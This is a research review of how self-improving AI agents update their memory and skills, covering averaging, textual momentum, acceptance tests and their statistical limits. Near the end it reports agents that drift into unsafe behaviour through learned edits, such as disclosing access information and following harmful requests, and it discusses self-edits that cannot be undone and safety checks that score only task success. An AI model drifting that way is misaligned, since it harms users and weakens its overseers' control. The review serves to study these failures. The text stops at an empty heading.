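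In a test of the design on ScienceWorld, four reliable skills were deliberately corrupted in each run. The system reviewed a corrupted skill after 3.8 uses on average, compared with 9.7 for a version with only the slow average. Uses of corrupted skills in failed tasks fell from 17.9 to 6.4, and success after the corruption rose from 58.2% to 64.5%. Without any reviews, success was 49.3%. However, a sudden failure after a good record is the easiest case for a fast average. A skill that was bad from the start would have low fast and slow averages, with little gap between them.

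AECG also filters the evidence it averages. A failed task counts against a skill only if two separate model calls attribute the failure to that skill with enough confidence. This keeps good skills from being penalized for other mistakes. But if both calls miss the same kind of fault, the failures it causes never enter either average.

### Averaging weights and averaging text

Outside agent memory, an EMA can smooth a model's learned weights directly. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained a tiny neural network on 1,000 very hard sudoku puzzles. Because networks of this kind tended to overfit such small datasets quickly and then become unstable, she kept an EMA of the weights with β = 0.999. Accuracy on 423,000 test puzzles was 87.4% with the average and 79.9% without it, and the average also prevented sharp collapses during training.

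An exponential moving average works on a network's weights because they are numbers, which can be averaged. After each training step, every averaged weight moves 0.1% of the way towards the newly trained value. One bad step therefore has little effect on the averaged network, and later steps can cancel it before it does much harm.

An EMA can make a bad edit less likely to enter memory, but it doesn't weaken the edit once the agent reads it. MAA, MemRL and AECG average the scores for text and leave the text unchanged. Text can't be averaged the way numbers can, since no sentence lies 10% of the way from "check the microwave first" to "check the oven first". An edit that enters memory with an average score of +0.1 therefore changes the agent's instructions as much as it would with a score of +10.

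A developer could ask a model to blend two versions of a memory, or give it a written record of past edits as a textual form of momentum. Either way, the model writes new text that has not been scored, and it may drop details or add errors.

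## Can the edits themselves be smoothed?

When developers train a neural network, they often smooth the updates with a technique called momentum. Each batch of data yields a gradient $g_t$, a list of numbers giving the direction in which to change each weight. The optimiser adds the gradient to a fading total of earlier ones and moves the weights according to that total:

$$v_t = \gamma\, v_{t-1} + g_t$$

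With γ = 0.9, a mistaken gradient of +1 followed by a correct one of −1 leaves a total of −0.1, so the two nearly cancel. If no opposing gradient follows, the mistake still loses a tenth of its remaining weight with each update.

Several systems imitate momentum with text. In textual momentum, the optimiser is a model that reads a record of recurring problems and past fixes before it writes each edit. Old complaints in the record do not fade by themselves, and opposite complaints do not cancel out. The model reads both and chooses an edit, which may differ on another run.

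### Three pieces of past feedback

Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DLPO*, adapted seven techniques from neural-network training to the writing of prompts, mostly for maths problems. GPT-4o-mini solved the problems, and GPT-4o criticised the results and revised the prompt. A single revision could leave the prompt looking entirely different. The team's formula for momentum closely follows the numerical one:

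$$G_{\text{final}} = G_{\text{current}} + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \gamma^i\, G_{\text{past},i}$$

Here each $G$ is a piece of written feedback, so nobody can compute the sum. Peng and colleagues set no value for γ. Instead, they put the last three pieces of feedback into the optimiser's prompt, told it that the later ones were more relevant, and told it to make larger changes if the same complaints kept returning. Numerical momentum also takes larger steps when gradients agree, but the instruction does not cover conflicting feedback. Feedback more than three updates old drops out of the prompt all at once.

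On two sets of maths problems, the team counted how many updates the prompt needed to reach a target accuracy and hold it for three updates in a row. Adding momentum to a limit on how many sentences could change per update reduced that number. Either the past feedback or the instruction to make larger changes could explain the speedup. The count also ends after three good updates, so it would miss a later decline.

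However, momentum gave lower and less stable final accuracy than a rival technique that shows the optimiser high-scoring and low-scoring past prompts side by side. Peng and colleagues left momentum out of their recommended recipe. The recipe includes a rule that compares accuracy before and after each edit and accepts a worse prompt only with a probability that shrinks over time. After about 25 updates on a multilingual maths test, the recipe's final prompts averaged 86.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points across three runs. TextGrad, an earlier optimiser without these additions, averaged 61.8%, with a standard deviation of 17.6. The recipe achieved this stability without momentum, though it changed several things at once.

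### Going back to prompts that scored well

A second method, first posted in 2025, weights past prompts by their scores instead of their age. It comes from *Scaling Textual Gradients via Sampling-Based Momentum* (Ding, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which found that the newest prompt was often a poor one. When TextGrad learned from five algebra problems at a time, its prompt scored over 20 points higher on validation problems after 56 updates than after 24. Scores also fluctuated with larger batches.

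Their method keeps every past prompt with a running average of its validation scores. At each update, it does three things:

1. It samples five past prompts, favouring those with higher averages.
2. It tests all five on a fresh batch of validation problems and updates their averages.
3. It picks the best of the five, and the optimiser revises that prompt using the feedback already attached to it.

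This is more like restoring a saved version than like momentum. A bad prompt loses influence because it scores badly, but a faulty line that all the high-scoring prompts share will remain. A variant comes closer to blending text by writing the new prompt in blocks, each guided by one of the five past prompts chosen at random.

Adding the method to TextGrad raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 73.0% to 74.1%, and adding the variant raised it to 74.6%. Ding and colleagues report a 2.2-point gain for the variant, but they measure it against a weaker version of TextGrad that always returned to its best prompt so far. Against the stronger version, the gain is 1.6 points. Their method also tests five candidates at every update, so the gain could come from this extra testing.

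The largest runs had about 140 updates, enough for a decline to appear. However, the team reported test accuracy for the prompt with the best validation score, so damage from later updates would not affect the results.

### A record of recurring problems

Wang, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGrad*, keep a much longer history. Their agent works on spreadsheets with the help of a written skill, and it learns from 40 tasks that it failed with the original version of that skill. Each of ten updates uses four of these tasks:

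1. The agent attempts the tasks with the current skill.
2. A model diagnoses each failure. For each success, it compares the attempt with the earlier failure on the same task and describes what changed.
3. A "momentum agent" files the diagnoses in a record of recurring patterns and writes notes on what to change now.
4. A fourth model reads all of this and edits the skill.

The entry for each pattern lists every update in which it appeared, with the diagnosis and attempted fix. After a pattern has appeared three times despite small fixes, the editing model is told to consider a larger change, such as moving the advice into a separate file. The momentum agent can rewrite the pattern's description and the current advice, but its instructions forbid it to delete anything from the log of updates. An old diagnosis therefore loses no weight with age, and a wrong one loses influence only if a model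 identifies the mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their textual momentum involves no arithmetic accumulation or decay.

With GPT-5.4 and SkillGrad, the agent solved an average of 71.1% of 120 held-out tasks over three runs. It solved 55.8% with the original skill and 62.5% with no skill.

The researchers tested momentum by removing it from one run. The score was 72.5% with momentum and 65.8% without it, a difference of eight tasks. Over the last six updates, the agent solved 16 of 24 training tasks (four per update) with momentum and 11 without it. Both results were better with momentum, but each version was run only once, so both differences could be due to chance.

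SkillGrad has no acceptance test, so acceptance testing cannot explain the difference. Extra analysis could explain it, because removing momentum removes the whole third step, including a model call that analyzes the current batch and suggests changes. Keeping that call but hiding the older entries would show whether the history itself helps.

Wang and colleagues also continued one run past its usual end. Accuracy was 63.3% after the first update, 67.5% after the seventh, 72.5% after the tenth and 70.0% after the thirteenth. The final drop is only three tasks, which is weak evidence of a decline. But the run was also short. In the ScienceWorld experiments where GPT-5.4-mini kept updating its memory, scores didn't peak until around step 20.

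The first edit added about 1,170 words to the skill. Each later edit, through the tenth, added about 330 words and removed few, so the edits did not keep shrinking the way they might if the optimiser were settling down. The cost of an update rose from about $0.35 to $0.85, mainly because two of the models had to read the skill and the record, which were both growing.

### An edit budget that shrinks when results vary

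*SKILLADAM* (2026) borrows from Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks. Adam keeps one running average of gradients to steady the direction of its updates, and another of squared gradients to set their size. SkillAdam replaces the first average with an issue tracker, which lists each known problem, its status, the fixes tried and how well they worked. A model maintains the tracker and reopens an issue if the same failure returns. The tracker gives the optimiser test results showing which fixes failed, but the optimiser still determines how much weight those results carry.

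SkillAdam replaces the second average with a calculation. The agent attempts each batch twice, once with the current skill and once with the edited one. The system measures how much the changes in score vary from task to task. It keeps an exponential moving average of this variance, $V_t$, and uses it to limit the size of the next edit:

$$\text{budget} = \max\!\left(b_{\min},\ \left\lfloor b_{\text{base}}\left(1 - \min\!\left(\tfrac{V_t}{V_{\max}},\,1\right)\right)\right\rfloor\right)$$

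If the last few edits helped some tasks and hurt others, the next edit must be small. The influence of old variation literally decays, at a fixed rate, but this affects only how much the optimiser may change.

The budget responds to how much an edit's results vary across tasks, not to whether the edit helps or harms. Suppose an edit fixes two tasks in a batch of four and breaks the other two. The changes are +1, +1, −1 and −1, with a variance of 1.33. If the edit breaks all four tasks, the variance is zero, the same as if it had fixed all four. A uniformly harmful edit would therefore loosen the limit on the next one, although SkillAdam's acceptance test should reject the harmful edit. Chance also affects the budget, because an agent whose results differ between attempts will produce some variance even if the edit does nothing.

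The researchers removed these two parts in turn while training Claude Sonnet 4.5 on DeepPlanning, a benchmark of shopping and travel planning. The table converts their percentages into the number of tasks solved.

| Version | Shopping tasks solved (of 60) | Travel tasks solved (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 27 | 7 |
| No edit budget | 25 | 1 |
| No edit budget or issue tracker | 22 | 1 |
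| No skill | 19 | 0 |

All three trained versions followed the same protocol, so the acceptance test probably did not cause the differences. With the issue tracker, the agent completed three more shopping tasks but no more travel tasks. Adding the edit budget raised the totals by two shopping tasks and six travel tasks. The agent attempted each task only once, and the experiment has no version with the budget but without the tracker. *SKILLADAM* acknowledges that this design cannot show what the tracker contributes to the full system.

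SkillAdam's evidence of stability is a graph of one training run on the easiest shopping tasks. Every version of the skill that it accepted scored above the initial 40%. But it found a strong revision at the first update, when the tracker was empty and the budget was at its starting value, so neither form of smoothing could have helped find it. Both forms of smoothing and the acceptance test may have helped protect that revision afterwards. The graph tracks test scores during training, but one run with few updates and 25 test tasks is weak evidence about whether scores decline later in training.

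### Merging critiques that conflict

Text might cancel contradictory evidence if a model reconciled the conflicting advice before anyone edited the memory. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MASkills*, try this with teams of agents that each have a skill library. After every attempt, a model judges whether each skill helped the team compared with not using it, and turns its verdict into a suggested change. Another model merges the suggestions from a batch of attempts into one direction $G^{(m)}$ for each skill, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. The momentum step follows:

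$$K^{(m+1)} = \mathrm{Edit}\left(K^{(m)},\, G^{(m)},\, G^{(m-1)}\right)$$

The editing model reads the current skills $K^{(m)}$, the new direction and the direction from the previous cycle. Numerical momentum includes a contribution from every past gradient, but this formula includes only one past direction. Older directions affect the edit only through the changes they made to the skills.

Merging text can reconcile conflicting critiques by adding a condition, which averaging numbers cannot do. Suppose an agent receives three critiques in favour of running a second search and one against it because it wasted time. An average would keep half the push towards searching twice. A model could instead write that the agent should search again only if the first result is unclear, which might address all four critiques. But the model could also follow whichever critique is worded most confidently,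 and no rule requires it to count how many critiques agree.

Yao and colleagues did not test merging separately. They did remove other parts of the system, and momentum mattered least of the four they tried:

| Version | LoCoMo, multi-step questions | GAIA |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 17.2 | 23.3 |
| No momentum | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| No credit for individual skills | 14.2 | 17.1 |
| No merging or pruning of skills | 13.9 | 13.0 |
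| No validation check | 6.6 | 13.5 |

LoCoMo tests question answering over very long conversations, and GAIA tests general assistant tasks such as web research. The validation check restores the old skills if the new ones score clearly worse on separate tasks. Removing the check lowered scores by about 10 points on each benchmark, compared with about 1 point for removing momentum. All the other versions kept the check, so it may have hidden some of the benefit of momentum by catching bad edits first.

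The paper does not give the number of cycles or repeat runs, and it does not plot the version without the check. That version's low final scores could have come from harmful edits building up or from a few very bad edits. Even with the check, some damage could accumulate, because the check allows a small drop each time to account for noise.

### Small steps and a slow section

SkillOpt, by Yang and colleagues, has the most elaborate set of controls. Besides its validation check, it limits edits in two ways.

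The first is a cap on the number of changes per update, which starts at four and falls to two. The optimiser ranks its proposed changes and keeps only the highest-ranked ones, up to the cap.

The second is a protected section of the skill that ordinary edits cannot change. From the second epoch (one pass through the training tasks) onwards, the agent attempts the same 20 tasks with both the current skill and the one from the end of the previous epoch. A model then rewrites the protected section based on which tasks improved, which got worse and which failed both times, and the new version must also pass the validation check. Yang and colleagues compare this to momentum, but each rewrite replaces the last, so earlier guidance survives only if the model repeats it. The side-by-side test may be the more valuable feature, because it gives the model direct evidence of harm from edits already in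 use, which Marginal Advantage Accumulation never collects.

The optimiser also keeps two records that the agent never sees: notes on which kinds of edit have worked, and a list of the edits rejected during the current epoch.

SkillOpt scored best or tied for best in all 52 combinations of model, benchmark and agent software tested. With GPT-5.5 in ordinary chat, the average over six benchmarks rose from 58.8% without a skill to 82.3% with one. Those comparisons test the whole system. The team also tested the effect of removing individual parts, using GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks, including SearchQA, a question-answering test, and LiveMathematicianBench, which asks about recent mathematical theorems.

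| Version | SearchQA | SpreadsheetBench | LiveMathematicianBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.1 | 77.5 | 61.3 |
| No cap on changes | 84.6 | 75.7 | 57.3 |
| No list of rejected edits | 85.5 | 72.9 | 58.9 |
| No private notes | 85.1 | 75.7 | 58.1 |
| No private notes or protected section | 86.3 | 55.0 | 59.7 |

Removing both the private notes and the protected section lowered the SpreadsheetBench score by 22.5 points, the largest drop in the table. Without private notes, the protected section added 20.7 points on SpreadsheetBench but lowered the other two scores by 1.2 and 1.6 (last two rows). The large gain may be real, but it appeared on only one benchmark. Removing the section also removes the side-by-side attempts and an extra chance to make an edit each epoch, so the gain may not come from slower updating.

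The evidence for small steps is weaker. Removing the cap lowered all three scores, by 1.8 to 4.0 points. But when the team varied the cap from 1 to 16 changes, a cap of 16 did at least as well as a cap of 4 on every benchmark. In that experiment, the skill trained with a cap of 4 scored 56.5% on LiveMathematicianBench, 4.8 points below the score in the table above for what appear to be the same settings. That difference is larger than any of the losses from removing the cap.

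These runs provide little evidence about long-term decline. Each lasted four epochs, and in the six runs where the team counted accepted edits, the final skill contained only one to four, so errors had little opportunity to build up. The validation check also prevents the accepted skill's validation score from falling, regardless of the other controls. Yang and colleagues conclude that SkillOpt's results depend heavily on this check, but none of the versions in their tables runs without it.

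## Do acceptance tests keep harmful edits out?

An acceptance test keeps out most edits that do severe harm, but a test with few tasks lets through nearly half of those that do slight harm. In the usual design, which SkillOpt follows, the agent attempts a set of validation tasks with the old memory and with the edited one, and the system keeps the edit only if the new score is higher. Other systems use a model to predict some or all of the results instead of running the tasks, or add tasks that the agent is likely to fail if a lesson in its memory is too broad.

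### What a small test can miss

Suppose an agent solves about 60% of its tasks, and the validation set has 50 tasks. Each score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 50}$, or about 7 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 10. If an edit lowers the true success rate by 2 points, that loss is only a fifth of the standard error of the difference. The edited memory will still score higher than the old one, and so pass the test, about 42% of the time. With 1,000 validation tasks, it will pass about 18% of the time.

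The table gives the chance that a harmful edit passes, with half of all exact ties counted as passes.

| True cost of the edit | 50 tasks | 200 tasks | 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 42% | 34% | 18% |
| 5 points | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| 10 points | 15% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Small tests also reject many good edits. With 50 tasks, an edit that gains 2 points passes only 58% of the time. If half of all proposed edits gain 2 points and half lose 2, 42% of the accepted edits will be harmful, compared with 50% if the system accepted everything.

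If the agent attempts the same tasks with both versions of its memory, the noise comes only from tasks that it solves with one version and fails with the other. If $d$ is the share of such tasks and $n$ is the number of tasks, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. If an edit fixes 4% of tasks and breaks 6%, the standard error with 200 shared tasks is 2.2 points, about the same as for 1,000 tasks with independent scores.

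Testing the agent with and without the edit on the same tasks helps less when its results vary from one attempt to the next. In the *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* experiment, 27% of matched attempts had different outcomes with and without the edit. At that rate, 50 shared tasks give a standard error of 7.4 points for the difference in success rate, not much better than the 10 points for independent scores.

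Reusing one validation set many times favours lucky edits. Suppose 20 versions of a memory are equally good, and each gets an independent score on 50 tasks. On average, the highest score will be about 13 points above the true success rate. A system that keeps the top scorer will record the gap as progress, and may later reject a better version that can't match the lucky score. Rerunning the top scorer on the same tasks corrects for luck in individual attempts, but only new tasks can reveal whether its advice just happens to suit those 50.

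A validation check did not prevent a large loss in one comparison by Zhou and colleagues, who tested EvoSkill, a method that keeps an edit only if it raises a validation score (according to Wang and colleagues). On ScienceWorld, GPT-5.5 scored about 22 points lower with EvoSkill's skill than with a fixed model-written skill. The validation set had 48 tasks, and a single edit that lowers performance by 22 points would pass a test of that size only about 1% of the time. The loss more likely came from several smaller mistakes, or from validation tasks that differed from the test tasks. EvoSkill may also have started from a weaker skill.

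### Predicting the result from the text

Running hundreds of tasks after every edit is impractical for an agent that updates its memory after each task. Wang and colleagues built EvoGuard to do the testing in advance. They had already scored more than 2,000 ALFWorld skills on 100 private tasks each, using over 200,000 attempts. From these results, they made 24,000 pairs of skills whose scores differed by at least 10 points, and trained Qwen3-4B to pick the better skill in each pair from the text alone. This trained selector compares the current skill with the latest rewrite, and the system keeps the one it picks. Each choice takes 24 milliseconds and requires no new task attempts.

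The selector picked the better skill in 95.0% of pairs held out of training, and in 86.3% of pairs where one skill was a rewrite of the other. Before training, the same model was right 48.2% of the time, largely because it answered "A" to 72% of the prompts. The trained selector may be less accurate in use, because most rewrites change the score by less than 10 points and it was not trained on differences that small.

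The selector still made a large difference. With the two smaller agents, average success on ALFWorld was 56.5% with EvoGuard, 45.5% with accept-all updating and 36.7% with no skill. With Qwen3-32B, which supplied none of the training results, success was 69.2% with EvoGuard and 57.4% with accept-all updating.

Wang and colleagues tried three versions of an untrained judge, including one that reasoned at length before choosing. With the smaller agents, all three did about as well as accepting every rewrite. The untrained judges accepted around 70% of rewrites, while EvoGuard accepted around 43%. EvoGuard's skills were also about a third shorter, but brevity alone doesn't explain the gain, because agents that used a randomly chosen earlier version had even shorter skills and averaged only 44.4%.

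The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. On ScienceWorld, where accept-all updating had not helped, EvoGuard raised the success rate from 10.2% to 15.3%. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench and on WebShop, EvoGuard's lead over accept-all updating was small enough to be due to chance.

On some types of chore, agents did worse with EvoGuard than with no skill. On the heating tasks where accept-all updating had cut Qwen3-32B's success from 50.7% to 15.9%, success with EvoGuard was still 33.3%. On tasks that involve moving two objects, Qwen3-8B scored 61.1% with no skill and 50.0% with EvoGuard, although this gap could be due to chance. Every skill starts out empty, and the selector could have kept it empty by rejecting every rewrite. But the selector compares only the current skill with the newest rewrite, so once it has replaced the empty skill with a harmful one, it can't restore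 the empty one.

EvoGuard also needs a new selector for each benchmark, so the large amount of testing it requires is worthwhile only if an agent does similar tasks for a long time.

### Looking for tasks that break a lesson

An average score can hide harm to particular tasks. The calendar rule about "reschedule" requests, for example, helped on its target tasks but failed on some that only looked similar. Tang and colleagues designed a falsification test to find such failures before a lesson enters memory.

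A model first restates the lesson as a hypothesis with four parts: when the lesson applies, what the agent should do, what should happen as a result, and how to check the outcome. The agent then attempts three groups of tasks with and without the lesson:

- **Target tasks (8):** The lesson should help on these, and must raise the average score by at least 3 points.
- **Falsification tasks (16):** These include lookalikes and other cases where the lesson might not apply. It may fail on at most 5% of them.
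- **Regression tasks (16):** The agent already solves these, and the lesson may lower their average score by at most 1 point.

If a lesson helps but fails in a recognisable set of cases, a model narrows its conditions once and the agent repeats the test. The system rejects lessons that fail again. It also tracks failures after a lesson enters memory and stops retrieving lessons that have too many.

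In one run, the test accepted 104 of 380 candidate lessons. With the full test, 3.6% of accepted lessons were harmful, compared with 10.6% when the falsification tasks were left out. Including those tasks raised the average AppWorld score from 75.8 to 78.8. When a model judged the lessons instead, the score was 74.1, which is consistent with the poor results of EvoGuard's untrained judges. In a separate breakdown, harm rates reached 13.1% on individual benchmarks, so the test may be less protective in some settings than the overall rate suggests.

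Sixteen falsification tasks are too few to show that a lesson's failure rate is below 5%. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a lesson must pass all 16 to stay below 5%. A lesson with a true failure rate of 5% would pass them all only 44% of the time, and one with a true rate of 10% would still do so 19% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5% requires 59 tasks without a failure.

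Tang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a stricter version of the test, which compares confidence limits rather than plain averages with the thresholds. The final tasks must also have played no part in writing or narrowing the lesson. Even the basic test takes 80 attempts to try 40 tasks with and without one lesson, and the system may propose three lessons after a single task.

### When is an edit safe to adopt?

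An edit can break some tasks and still improve the agent overall if it fixes enough others. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives how much such an edit must fix.

Let $Z$ be the agent's current failure rate. The edit's effect on tasks that the agent now fails adds $L$ to its overall score, where $L$ is $Z$ times the average gain on those tasks. On tasks that the agent now solves, suppose the edit changes the expected score by at most $\delta$ on average, counting gains and losses alike. In the worst case, all of that change is loss. If $J$ is the agent's expected score over all user tasks, then

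$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}} \ge L - (1-Z)\,\delta$$

The edit is therefore sure to improve the average if $L > (1-Z)\,\delta$. Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and an edit changes its expected score on the rest by an average of 5 points. At worst, those changes lower the overall average by 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. To outweigh that loss, the edit must raise the average score on the failed tasks by more than 7.5 points.

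The theory assumes that the model and the scoring rule stay fixed, that every score lies between 0 and 1, and that the validation tasks are a representative sample of what users will ask. Its guarantee covers only the average score, so an edit can meet the condition and still make the agent fail a few tasks completely.

Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so Cai and colleagues' test estimates them and allows for measurement error. It accepts an edit only if the estimated gain on failed tasks is high enough, the change on solved tasks is small enough, and the overall gain is still positive after subtracting the error margins. If those margins hold at every update, the guaranteed gains add up, even though each edit depends on earlier ones. This rules out a steady build-up of harm only if the developer keeps the total chance of error across all updates low. The test also needs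 fresh reference data after each accepted edit, because the edit changes which tasks the agent fails.

This caution creates a performance ceiling. As the agent improves, it has fewer failures left to fix, and eventually the possible gain is too small to cover the assumed loss. The test can approve a further edit only if

$$J_{\text{old}} < 1 - (1-Z)\,\delta - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the combined measurement error. For example, take an agent with pass-or-fail scores, a $\delta$ of 5 points and an $\varepsilon$ of 10 points. Once it solves about 86% of its tasks, the test can't approve any further improvement, however good the edit is.

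Cai and colleagues get past this ceiling with a second test, which subtracts the measured loss on solved tasks instead of the largest loss the test would allow. An edit that harms nothing then needs only a small gain to pass. But small gains are hard to tell apart from small losses, so for a fixed failure rate, the minimum number of runs needed in the worst case at least doubles each time the remaining gap to a perfect score halves.

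In an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, a model proposed 288 changes to the agent's problem-solving program, and a strict validation test with 48 tasks rejected all but two. The researchers then ran the agent three times on each of 56 other tasks, and about 95 of the 288 changes appeared to meet the target.

Many of those 95 may not have been improvements. The target required a contribution of at least 5 points from failed tasks but allowed an average change of 50 points on solved ones. Under the researchers' condition, these limits would guarantee improvement only for an agent that failed more than 90% of its tasks. Still, extra runs confirmed that one rejected change raised the score on the 56 tasks by at least 5.6 points. It had failed because the validation test could not measure its benefit precisely enough.

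### Useful edits in rejected revisions

A test that judges several edits together can also reject good ones. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read revisions that had failed validation and pick up to three promising edits from each. With only those edits, the agent solved more of the training tasks than it had with the previous skill. The edits came from those same tasks, so this result does not show that they would help on new ones.

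EVISKILL, the team's system, gives such edits another chance. It links each proposed edit to the part of a trajectory that prompted it, repeats the recorded actions up to that point, and has the agent continue with the edited skill. A model then compares the new behaviour with the old and accepts the edit, rejects it or suggests a correction. Between 21% and 43% of edits failed this first check, depending on the benchmark.

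The system combines the surviving edits into one revision and tests it on 48 to 57 validation tasks. If the revision fails, the agent replays the edits separately. Edits that pass go on a provisional list, and the agent uses them while it gathers more experience. They reach the final skill only if a later revision passes validation.

Across 18 runs of four rounds each, the system put 96 edits on provisional lists, and 73% of them later entered an accepted skill. Some of those edits may have been useless, because when a revision passes, every provisional edit enters the skill with it, useful or not. Each new round also gives the same edit another chance to benefit from a lucky validation score.

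Carrying edits and evidence from one round to the next seemed to help. Without it, average success on AppWorld across three GPT models fell from 89.7% to 85.5%. Without the replay check, average success fell by 4.6 points. Each difference is about two standard errors, not counting variation between training runs.

### Ordinary noise in the evidence

Acceptance tests judge edits after a model has written them, and the evidence behind those edits may already be wrong. In October 2026, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning*, introduced a benchmark that adds everyday errors to an agent's learning experience. They tested four kinds:

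- irrelevant or misleading remarks in the instructions
- outdated or irrelevant material among the files and pages the agent searches
- gaps in the trajectory, with about 25% of the characters missing from the agent's recorded text and tool outputs
- results attached to the wrong attempt

None of these changed the correct answers or made a task impossible. After learning, the agents attempted clean held-out tasks with their skills frozen, so any loss came from what they had learned. The researchers compared ACE with SkillOpt and RethinkSkill, which check edits on validation tasks.

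The table gives average scores over six benchmarks. The noisy-learning column averages the four kinds of noise.

| Method and model | Before learning | Clean learning | Noisy learning | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.3 | 74.5 | 71.5 | 9% |
| ACE, GPT-5.2 | 61.4 | 64.0 | 62.1 | 27% |
| RethinkSkill, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.3 | 75.9 | 72.4 | 25% |
| RethinkSkill, GPT-5.2 | 61.4 | 66.9 | 62.4 | 18% |
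| SkillOpt, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.3 | 77.7 | 75.5 | 65% |
| SkillOpt, GPT-5.2 | 61.4 | 67.5 | 63.9 | 41% |

Noise harmed all three methods. Misleading material in the files did the most damage, leaving 25.5% of the gain from clean learning, compared with 42.1% for noisy instructions. Gaps in the records and mismatched results were nearly as harmful as misleading material, even though the agent had carried out the original tasks under clean conditions.

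SkillOpt kept more of its gain than ACE or RethinkSkill, and its average never fell below the starting score, while theirs did in 5 of their 16 combinations of model and noise. Validation alone can't explain SkillOpt's advantage, because RethinkSkill also uses it and lost more points than ACE. Yu and colleagues point out that validation tests each update as a whole, so an unsupported rule can get through along with useful ones.

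In one test, the gap between the results of learning from clean and noisy experience widened with repeated learning. ACE with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 79.6% before learning, went through the same spreadsheet tasks up to three times. Between the first and third passes, its held-out score rose from 85.0% to 90.0% with clean experience but fell from 76.3% to 73.8% with noisy experience. Compounding errors could produce this pattern, but most of the widening came from the improvement with clean experience, and the 2.5-point drop with noisy experience could be due to chance.

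### Does reviewing every edit pay off?

Some systems save time by having a model read each edit instead of running the agent. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (Feng, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes SkillPivot, which finds the step where a failed attempt began to go wrong. A stronger model continues from that step, and if it succeeds, the system writes an edit based on the difference between the two endings. A reviewer model then scores the edited skill from 0 to 1 on keeping the useful old rules and on adding advice that applies beyond the original failures. The edit passes if both scores exceed 0.5.

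Feng and colleagues compared versions of their agent with and without review on ToolQA, a set of questions that require tools such as databases. On some groups of questions, the version without review scored slightly higher, probably because the reviewer had rejected useful edits. They argue that review protects an agent in the long run as bad edits accumulate, but the comparison covers only short-term results, so it does not test that claim.

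Their main experiment suggests that this kind of review does not fully protect earlier gains. The system learned from six groups of 238 questions, one group after another, with review in place. Accuracy on the sixth group, before the system had learned from it, rose from 54.6% to 58.9% after updates from the first three groups, then fell to 54.8% after updates from the first five. The drop is about three times the spread between repeat runs, so it is probably not due to chance. Average accuracy over all six groups still rose throughout, but the later averages include more questions that the system had already learned from.

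### Undoing an edit that passed

Any test will sometimes accept a bad edit, so a developer also needs a way to reverse one. If the memory is only text, restoring a saved copy is enough. But some agents also edit their own tools and the software around them, and those changes can have lasting effects outside the memory.

*EvoUndo* tested whether an agent's edits to itself could be reversed in situations other than the one where the agent made them. In 600 tasks that each allowed one self-edit, 197 edits made the agent more capable but failed this test. That is about a third of the tasks, and a larger share of the useful edits if some tasks produced no useful edit.

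Ordinary repair methods, such as asking the model to try again, fixed none of the 197 edits, mainly because the commands available for undoing changes were too limited. Even with perfect information, those commands could reverse only 48 of the edits, while a richer set could reverse 191. When the model had the richer set, it repaired 142 of the 143 edits that only this set could reverse. All 197 edits would have passed an acceptance test that measured only task success, and the test would not have shown that they were hard to undo.

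## Does unsafe behaviour also build up over long runs?

Memory updates often make an agent less safe, but in most experiments so far, safety drops early and then levels off. Acceptance tests and running averages offer little protection because nearly all of them score edits by task success, which an edit can raise by making the agent act when it should stop.

### Edits with equal scores and unequal safety

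Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, give a simple example. An agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal and should not disturb some sushi on a conveyor belt. Four candidate programs reached the goal in five steps and earned the same task reward. Two of them had a perfect score on a hidden safety measure, and the other two scored zero. A test that reads only the reward and the number of steps must treat all four alike. If $\mathbf{r}(u)$ is everything the test reads about edit $u$, then for any decision rule $g$

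$$\mathbf{r}(u) = \mathbf{r}(v) \;\Rightarrow\; g(\mathbf{r}(u)) = g(\mathbf{r}(v))$$

Neither changing the threshold nor averaging more scores of the same kind can separate the safe programs from the unsafe ones. The proof covers only exact ties. Otherwise, an unsafe edit would rank lower as usual if it hurt task performance, and higher if it improved it.

Ordinary feedback can produce such edits without an attacker. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave a personal-assistant agent five tasks to learn from, then five safety tests with updating switched off. The agent received feedback on whether it had completed a task, but never on whether it had acted safely. In one case, it turned a useful habit into a general rule and later disclosed access information that the recipient did not need, while a copy that had never updated did not disclose it. The researchers searched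 for tasks on which only the updated agent failed, so their results don't measure how common such failures are.

Harmless experience can also make an agent more likely to carry out harmful requests. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with the attack success rate, the share of safety tests on which the agent behaves unsafely. After agents learned workflows from harmless tasks, the rate rose for all seven models on all three safety benchmarks. On one set of 100 browser tests, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50%.

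The researchers attribute this to the lessons' content. Lessons from completed tasks describe how to act but rarely when to refuse. In a household simulation, one agent had stored advice to find and activate key components, such as lights. When told to light a candle and put it in a cabinet, the agent used that advice and planned every step. In a second experiment on the browser tests, GPT-4o's rate was 51% with lessons and 38% with extra instructions of the same length, so prompt length does not explain the effect.

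Some of the rise may have occurred because the agents became better at producing valid plans, rather than more willing to act unsafely. In the household tests, annotators attributed 18% to 39% of the newly unsafe responses, depending on the model, mainly to lessons that helped the agent format its plan correctly.

### More than 800 updates on harmless tasks

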